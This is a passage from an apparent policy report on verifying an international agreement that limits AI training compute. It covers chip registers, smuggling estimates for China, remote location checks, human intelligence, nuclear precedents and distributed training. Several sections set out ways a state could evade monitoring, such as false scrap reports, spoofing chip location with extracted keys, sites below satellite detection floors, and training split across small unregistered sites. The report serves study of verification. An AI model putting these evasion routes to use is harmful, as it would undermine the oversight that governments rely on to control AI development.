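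Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at plants that process plutonium in bulk. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A complete register would have no measurement error of this kind, but owners could still falsely report chips as lost or scrapped. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. If chips last five years, owners of a steady stock of 20 million would report four million scrapped each year. If 1% of those reports were false, owners could hide 40,000 chips a year.

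### Chips smuggled into China

American export controls provide a practical test of chip tracking. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. American companies design most of these chips, and American officials can demand the companies' records, yet estimates of how many chips reached China illegally are still very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence about chips on sale inside China.

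For the first part, the researchers collected court cases and news reports covering about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the total. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found hardware equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China. Even so, the case shows that tracing chips to an owner does not prove that the owner still has them.

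Smaller schemes are also hard to spot. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said two men used a fake real estate company in Tampa to send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

The researchers discounted the uncertain allegations, then divided the total by the share of smuggling they think is discovered. The result depends heavily on that share, as a simplified version of their calculation shows. Three-quarters of the Supermicro hardware, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. The researchers assume that about 80% of what is alleged is accurate, which leaves 150,000. If investigators discover a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000. At 80% it is 190,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. The published 90% range for this part of the estimate is slightly wider, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.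 No one has measured the discovery rate for chips, so the researchers based theirs partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

One estimate of the chips on sale in China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The ranges for 2024 were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. After an adjustment for chips that never pass through a dealer, the central estimate is 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together.

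Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting sales.

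Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

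*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) argues that the high average price of the servers shows that many contain AI chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, and they estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100e, near or above the top of Epoch AI's range. Their estimate may be higher partly because it includes shipments in 2026.

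Discovery can also come too late. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is about 29,000 H100e, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a day. Prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro cofounder in March 2026. Officials had put some shipments on hold earlier, so they knew of the problem before the public did. But they would have needed to act within days to stop such a run.

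Export controls are weaker than a treaty register would be. They mainly regulate sales and transfers, and generally do not require every owner to keep proving it still has its chips. Reselling the chips inside China is also legal, so smugglers have little to fear once they arrive. If both governments enforced a register, smuggling would be harder, but a government that wanted a secret stock could still help the smugglers.

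### Chips made in China

Outside counts are weakest for chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, does not publish sales figures comparable to Nvidia's. Chips that stay in the country also leave no customs record. Epoch AI (2026) has no evidence of significant sales abroad, so it assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group.

Analysts can try to estimate production from the factories' equipment and materials. China cannot buy EUV machines, so its factories use older lithography machines that must print the finest patterns in several steps. This tends to reduce the yield, which is the share of processors that work. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 processors each, it makes 18,000 working processors at a yield of 30% and 36,000 at a yield of 60%. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers but not the yield could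 still be wrong by a factor of two. Supplies of imported memory would give another upper limit on production, but this limit would become less useful as Chinese companies learn to make their own memory.

A treaty could allow inspectors into Chinese factories, where they could count working chips directly. They would need to watch the testing stage closely, because a factory could label good chips as defective and remove them later. American intelligence services may already know more about these factories than the public does. But even a 20% error in Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100e for Chinese companies would be more than 200,000 H100e.

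### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can verify a chip's location by visiting the data center, checking the serial number and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes it. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start this immediately. They also discuss chips that can prove their location remotely.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs the reply with a private key, a secret number that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away by fiber (the signal travels both ways). A cautious monitor would allow 1,500 km, because radio signals travel faster. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip cannot reply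 faster than light allows.

The main weakness is that someone could extract a chip's private key and use another device to answer from the approved location while the real chip is elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method. A chip that stops answering may be broken, switched off or on its way to a secret site, so monitors would need a rule for how soon to inspect.

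This method suits export controls better than a treaty. To enforce an export ban, the United States needs to know whether a chip is in China or Malaysia. Under a treaty, it would need to know whether a Chinese chip was in its declared hall or in another building across town, and a distant server could not locate the chip that precisely. Inspectors could instead put a trusted device inside the hall. A reply within 10 microseconds would show that the chip was within about a kilometer of the device by fiber, but this test would work only if the chip responded almost instantly.

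### American rules on tracking

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted an exported chip. In the version a House committee approved in March 2026, location signals were only one option, and periodic audits could be enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could hide evidence before a predictable audit.

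The chip industry's public statements and reported private ones conflict on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

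In early December 2026, the act was part of the House's annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had also backed tighter chip controls. The act covers only chips in foreign countries, but a treaty would also require tracking chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

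Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has since November 19 required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

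The rule adds up data centers that work as one system, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between linked buildings. It is therefore a working example of a capacity threshold, although it depends on what exporters know about their customers. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over five weeks.

### Chips made before and after an agreement

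Once an agreement is in force, monitors could register each new chip at the packaging plant and require every later owner to confirm its arrival. If a shipment went missing, monitors would then know which serial numbers to look for. For chips made earlier, they would have to reconstruct the history from sales records, then find out whether each owner still had the chips. This would be easiest with the five American companies that hold most of the stock.

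If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips that existed when the agreement began would make up only 16% of it after two years. But any clusters hidden at the start would lose their value only as the chips wore out or became obsolete, which could take several years. Delaying the register while the stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100e would also add 30 million H100e to trace, and losing track of 1% of those would leave another 300,000 unaccounted for.

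Some older chips may not be in a data center. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so this stock is roughly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity and need no cooling, so monitors would need records or informants to find them.

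The Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are. Dealers have often sold them a few hundred at a time, and their owners may not want to report them. China could therefore submit an incomplete register without intending to cheat, and the United States would struggle to distinguish an honest omission from cheating. Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese companies and smuggled chips add up to between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If China had declared 1.5 million, its register could have been complete or could have left out more than a million.

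## Human sources, intercepted communications and the size of a project that could stay secret

Chip records can show that 100,000 chips are missing, but not whether someone lost them, resold them or is using them to train a forbidden model. The people running a hidden cluster would know, and so might many of those who built, supplied or paid for it. Intelligence services learn such secrets by recruiting informants, intercepting communications and following money. These methods do not depend on how a building looks or how much power it uses, so they could find a cluster that satellites and electricity meters would miss.

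*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Scher, who also led the work on the MIRI draft, expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, but thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs. Only the chips and data centers leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

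### What insiders could reveal

An engineer inside a covert project could tell a foreign government what the model is for, how many chips it is using and when the training run will finish. A driver or an electrician might know only that an ordinary-looking warehouse receives many servers, but analysts could use that to decide which building to examine. Wasil and colleagues include contractors and local residents among potential whistleblowers.

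The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies mainly on the parties' intelligence services to find secret projects, but also suggests that some insiders may come forward because they fear what they are building. Many people in the industry have such fears. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that July asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But exposing a secret government program is much more dangerous than signing a public letter, especially in an authoritarian state.

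To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests that governments offer them and their families asylum, and pay them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft concedes that a state might see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer to suppress employees' reports. The meetings would help most at declared companies, since a government would be unlikely to send the staff of a secret project to meet inspectors. But if people left a declared company to join a secret project, inspectors might notice their absence at the next meeting.

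Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials who do not want to talk. They might catch contradictions between people's accounts, but they have no dependable way to tell who is lying. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff polygraph tests, yet Scher notes that scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

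### Intercepts, stolen files and payments

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, might pick up a manager ordering more servers or two engineers discussing a failed training run. A service could also use cyber operations to copy purchase orders, staff lists or training logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests concentrating on AI developers, data centers and chip producers. Nobody outside the services knows how often this would work, since it depends on the target's security and on abilities that governments keep secret.

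Spending can also expose a secret project. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost around $310 million and 100,000 cost around $3.1 billion. A private group would struggle to spend that much without its bank or investors noticing, but a large state spends similar sums on many secret programs. Scher suggests that financial investigators look for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to track key components.

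The chip smuggling cases give some idea of how much secret buying is discovered. Courts and reporters documented less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate of the amount smuggled into China, often after the chips had arrived.

Human sources may matter most for sites that are hard to recognize from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other underground work. Teague and colleagues do not rule out underwater sites, but consider them less likely than underground or disguised sites on land.

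*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap, flood the world with disinformation and perhaps make electronic communications less secure. But it also points out that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a foreign officer will meet an informant, so human sources may also become harder to run.

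IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation, so it evidently considers their present methods inadequate.

### How many people would know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the people credited in the papers describing three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts exclude many others who might notice a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. But companies have reasons to share credit widely, and a covert project could manage with fewer people. OpenAI named only 85 of its contributors as "core".

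A simple model shows why numbers and time matter. Suppose each of *N* people has a chance *q* of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N* × *t*)

If *q* is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a project with 85 people has a 16% chance of exposure within two years. The chance is 44% with 287 people and 92% with 1,254. Doubling the length of the project has the same effect as doubling the staff.

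The result depends heavily on *q*, which nobody has measured for a secret AI project. If *q* were 0.01%, the chance for 1,254 people would fall from 92% to 22%. People's decisions are also not independent, because a state can screen all its staff for loyalty and threaten them with the same punishment.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know its purpose. The public learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima, but by then Soviet intelligence had details of the plutonium bomb's design from scientists inside the project, who had acted mostly out of political conviction.

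A large staff does not guarantee early discovery in a state that controls its people closely. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran an illegal biological weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments suspected something, but they did not understand the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

AI could reduce the number of people who know about a covert project. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their companies' AI research by 2028. Scher points out that a covert project would then need computing power but few or no human researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that it would still need people to lead it and to build and maintain the data center. If this reduced the staff from 287 to 50, the chance of exposure within two years would fall from 44% to 10%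 in the model above. The remaining insiders would also include fewer scientists who understood what the system could do.

### Four secret nuclear sites

The nuclear record shows how long discovery has taken. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that undeclared weapons and material could still exist. The table shows four cases in which a state secretly built, or was preparing to build, something it should have reported. The starting dates are approximate, and intelligence services may have known of some sites before the listed discovery dates.

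| Site or program | Work began | Discovery | Gap | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment program | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years | Small amounts of enriched uranium |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | Under construction |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | 3 years | Under construction |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | 6 years | Nearly finished |

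In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, a defector told American officials about an enrichment method they had not known Iraq was using. UN inspectors then photographed the equipment on trucks as Iraqis drove it away from a military base.

People also played a large part in two of the other discoveries. An exiled opposition group made the Natanz plant public, and analysts then identified it in satellite images. American analysts had noticed the building at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. They became confident that it held a reactor after Israel obtained photographs taken inside it, and Israel bombed it that September. At Fordow, Western intelligence services had watched the site for some time before the American,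 French and British leaders revealed it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the early inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but that the weapons programs behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. National intelligence services deserve much of the credit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these services.

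Delays of two or three years in detecting Natanz and Fordow were acceptable because neither plant had started enriching uranium. For AI, the same delay might be acceptable only for the largest sites, which can take years to build. A service might find one of these before it was finished. But 10,000 chips already running in an existing building could complete a forbidden run within days, and discovering them two years later would be too late to stop it.

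Four cases cannot show how often secret projects escape detection, because nobody can count those that remain secret. Other states found every project if there were only four, but missed half if there were eight. The average gap of five years is probably too low, because the table leaves out sites that are still hidden. Finding one that had been hidden for twenty years would raise the average.

South Africa shows that a state can finish such a project. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons program since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but they could not confirm that South Africa had built bombs. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after dismantling them, so it had broken no promise to the IAEA.

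Iraq, Iran and Syria were also easier targets than the United States or China would be. All three were under close watch and bought important equipment, materials or designs abroad, which gave foreign services more chances to detect their programs. China has a large domestic AI industry and strong counterintelligence. But inspectors and intelligence services learned from their failure in Iraq, and commercial satellite images are far better than they were in 1991.

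### Weapons that were not there

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Investigators then searched the country and found no chemical or biological weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

The claims about biological weapons relied heavily on one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. He invented a story about having worked on mobile laboratories for making them. About a hundred reports of what he said circulated in the American intelligence system, although German officials had not let the Americans question him directly.

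The mistake of 1991 contributed to the one in 2002 because analysts remembered how badly they had underestimated Iraq and were inclined to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Under an AI treaty, a state that had once found an undeclared cluster in a rival's territory might reason the same way about the next suspicious building. The consequences could be severe if the parties might eventually use force against a violator, as the MIRI draft envisages.

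### Combining clues

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change an analyst's mind. For each clue, the analyst asks how likely it would be if the building held a forbidden cluster, and how likely if it did not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the earlier example, a satellite search leaves 310 suspicious buildings, ten of which hide clusters of 10,000 H100e. Before learning anything else about one of these buildings, an analyst should put the odds that it hides a cluster at 10 to 300, or 1 to 30. The analyst then receives three clues about the building. The probabilities in the table are invented, since no published study measures them.

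| Clue | Chance if the building hides a cluster | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a cluster afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite search only | – | – | – | 3% |
| The owner bought equipment for densely packed servers | 50% | 5% | 10 | 25% |
| An informant says AI engineers work there | 30% | 5% | 6 | 67% |
| An intercepted call mentions a training run | 20% | 4% | 5 | 91% |

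Together the clues multiply the odds by 10 × 6 × 5 = 300, from 1:30 to 10:1, though none would have been convincing on its own.

This works only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue makes another more likely only by making the cluster more likely. Suppose the people on the intercepted call were repeating a rumor the informant had started. Given the informant's report, the call would be equally likely whether or not the cluster existed, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 67%. If the informant had invented the story, the probability would fall back to 25%.

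Counting one source many times is worse. If an analyst received the informant's claim in five reports and treated them as five separate sources, the analyst would multiply the odds by 6 five times and get a probability of 99.96% instead of 67%. Something similar can happen when many reports from a source like Curveball circulate without a clear statement that they come from the same person.

The probability depends on the starting odds as well as the clues. If the analyst had picked the building from a million, ten of which held clusters, the same three clues would raise the probability that it held one to only 0.3%. Human sources are therefore most useful when satellite images, purchase records or other evidence has already shortened the list, or when an informant can name a specific building and give details that inspectors can check.

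Failing to find a covert project is some evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a covert project, and that its intelligence services would have a 70% chance of finding one within two years if one existed. If they find nothing in that time, the government's estimate should fall to about 11%. Refusing to lower it at all would repeat the reasoning that failed in Iraq. The lower figure is reassuring, but 11% is still too high for a government that considers one such project a disaster.

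### How large a project could stay hidden

The most detailed attempt to estimate the size of a covert project accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040.

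A supplement on covert projects estimates, with an 80% interval, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began preparing a year before the deal and that both sides acted competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world total.

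Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, puts the share that would remain hidden at 1.5%, slightly above the top of that interval. It reports that the forecasters calculated a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Progress is expected to be this slow because the hidden project would have far less computing power than everyone else. But it could read all the published research, so better algorithms would help it as much as anyone. The proposal is therefore to let permitted AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a covert project could not match.

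*Plan A* also says that other states would very probably detect a project with 500,000 H100e. The authors are less sure of this than of their claim that by 2040 better lie detectors and new verification technology would let governments be confident that no such project existed. Lie detection is a weak point in this argument because the evidence for today's methods is poor. In their suggestions for further work, the authors say that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

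In reply to the objection that states would cheat, MIRI's researchers say they expect monitors to find the vast majority of existing chips. One of them guesses that monitors would miss the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips, which would gradually wear out. The researchers also argue that a covert project would need rare experts, and that governments could keep track of a few hundred or a few thousand people. They think leaders who believed that superintelligent AI could kill everyone would accept intrusive checks and threaten violators with force.

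Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious, concluding that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state actively conceals them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They note that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces for human sources to find.

The table shows how quickly projects of these sizes could complete two training runs at 40% utilization.

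| Estimate | Hidden H100e | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten: cannot be ruled out | 10,000–100,000 | 3 days to 7 hours | 8 years to 10 months |
| MIRI researcher's guess | 10,000–500,000 | 3 days to 1.4 hours | 8 years to 2 months |
| AI Futures Project's 80% interval for 2029 | 200,000–2.8 million | 3.5 hours to 15 minutes | 5 months to 10 days |

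Even the lowest estimate is far too high for chip controls alone to enforce the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. The draft also needs its informants, its threat of punishment and its restrictions on research to stop people from using the chips that monitors miss. Its reply to the objection is strongest if the research still requires human experts, and much weaker if AI can do it.

Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than a halt could, because the rest of the world keeps advancing. Under a halt, even a slow covert project could eventually overtake everyone else. One *AI 2040* author thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might bring a real one under a more drastic plan to dismantle the chip industry, because nobody else could make new chips.

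The three estimates are also closer than they look. If the AI Futures Project's percentages applied to the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, the hidden stock would be between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e, well within the range of the MIRI guess. Most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how many chips will exist when an agreement begins.

Intelligence services' chance of finding a large covert project in time depends mostly on whether they could find it before training started. A project with 500,000 H100e would take two months to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. If intelligence services had a 50% chance each year of discovering the project, they would have only an 11% chance of discovering it during those two months. If the project first spent two years acquiring chips and preparing buildings, their chance of finding it before the run ended would be 78%.

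## Small sites, spread-out training and falling compute needs

A project far smaller than 500,000 H100e can exceed the MIRI draft's training limit. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the planned total as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware as 11 Nvidia racks of 72 chips each. Together the racks are about as fast as 1,800 H100s and need roughly 1.5 MW with cooling, well below the 10 MW detection floor for satellites. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Hall expected the run to take about three months. Marin publishes its progress online, but a secret project could fit the same equipment into an ordinary commercial building.

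Small sites become more dangerous if developers can combine them to train one model, or can reach the same capability with less compute. Developers are making progress on both.

### Training one model at many sites

In an ordinary cluster, the chips exchange updates after every training step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. An office internet connection is thousands of times slower. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which avoids most of this traffic:

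1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how much every parameter has changed and sends out the changes.
4. The sites average the changes, update the shared model and start again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 5.0 and reaches 5.4 at one site and 5.2 at another. The average change is 0.3, so in the simplest version both sites continue from 5.3. If they exchange updates every 30 steps instead of every step, they need a thirtieth of the traffic. But the longer they train between exchanges, the more their copies differ, and the average of two good models can be worse than either.

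Sites can also compress their updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. In each round, a site sent only one in 64 of its changes, heavily rounded, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made the updates 146 times smaller. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), an uncompressed update of about 290 gigabytes (GB) would take more than six hours to send, while a compressed one of about 2 GB takes less than three minutes.

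The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the MIRI draft's limit. The model scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center on almost twice as much text. It did worse than Llama on five of the other six tests, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100e, so the MIRI draft would require every participant to register.

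Much smaller machines can also train a model together. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held one of seven parts of the model and passed its results to a machine holding the next part. An inspector who seized one machine would therefore have found only part of the model. The system was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s and kept running while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval under the MIRI draft.

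Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports training a model with 100 billion parameters at about 65% of data-center speed, but calls it "an early pretraining run".

These runs are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. In January, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the largest were about 1,000 times smaller than the run for xAI's Grok 4, but that their computing power was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes this as technically feasible but says independent developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A government that had already hidden a large stock of chips would not have that problem.

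Nobody has shown that hundreds of sites can train a leading model without losing most of their computing power to drift. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version in which sites do not wait for others that are slow or have failed. In simulations with 2.4 million chips and frequent failures, dividing the chips into 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%, but the real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

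### How much could unregistered sites train?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who uses only sites of up to 16 H100e, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. Each site has a 100 Mbit/s internet connection, and the developer has two years. Rahman works at MIRI, so the study partly tests the institute's own proposal.

The simulation multiplies the operations the chips perform by several efficiency factors. Exchanging updates less often reduces useful computing by 2–10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. Drift between the copies has the largest effect, leaving 15–90% of the computing useful. A small site also loses efficiency because it can hold only a small model, which learns less and less from additional data.

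With 34 sites, for example, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. Spreading out the work reduces this to the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP in one cluster. Because the model is too small for so much training, the result is only as good as 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP spent on a model of the ideal size. The last column of the table gives this adjusted figure.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute after adjusting for model size |
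|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Exceeding the MIRI draft's limit would be cheap, but larger runs quickly become poor value. Raising the target from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP makes the hardware more than 120 times as expensive but only triples the adjusted compute. Rahman notes that the adjustment is too large in mild cases, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run. But the model in the last row is not a mild case, since it receives 51 times the ideal amount of training data for its size.

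The larger estimates are also the least certain. Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then applied them to up to 250 times as many. Parshall corrected the simulator's search for the best arrangement and changed how it penalizes drift. In the revised version, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 131 sites rather than 4,706.

Using 131 sites instead of 4,706 is better for the developer and also makes the sites harder to find. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would need about 5,400 random visits if there were 131 sites, but about 150 if there were 4,706.

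A state has less reason than a private group to use such tiny sites, since it can protect larger ones from its own police and tax officials. It might prefer 20 sites of 5,000 H100s, each using about 6 MW, which is below the detection floor for satellites. At 40% utilization, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in ten months, or 19 months if drift wasted half the computing. At Rahman's prices the hardware would cost about $5 billion, a third more than the 4,706 small sites, which would take two years to complete a run a tenth the size. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite monitoring even if 16-chip sites never become practical for large runs.

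### Measures that make spread-out training harder

A slow enough internet connection would stop this kind of training. In the simulation, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $13 million at 1,000 Mbit/s, $31 million at 100 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. But a government would have to slow everyone's connection, since the average American connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57 Mbit/s. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much either, because the sites need less than 40 Mbit/s and can encrypt their traffic and vary its timing to look like ordinary use.

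Rahman recommends a chip register instead, because spread-out training wastes computing and so needs more chips. It also needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment at many addresses, and any of these people might report the training. Challenge inspections could find evidence at one site that leads to others. But inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, because the newer training methods can continue after losing some sites.

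Rahman expects these measures to work less well against governments than against private groups. He rates chip registers and challenge inspections "medium" against a state, and whistleblower programs "low", because a foreign reward program cannot easily reach people inside a secret government project.

### What counts as a cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires registration of any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they are networked to work on the same job.

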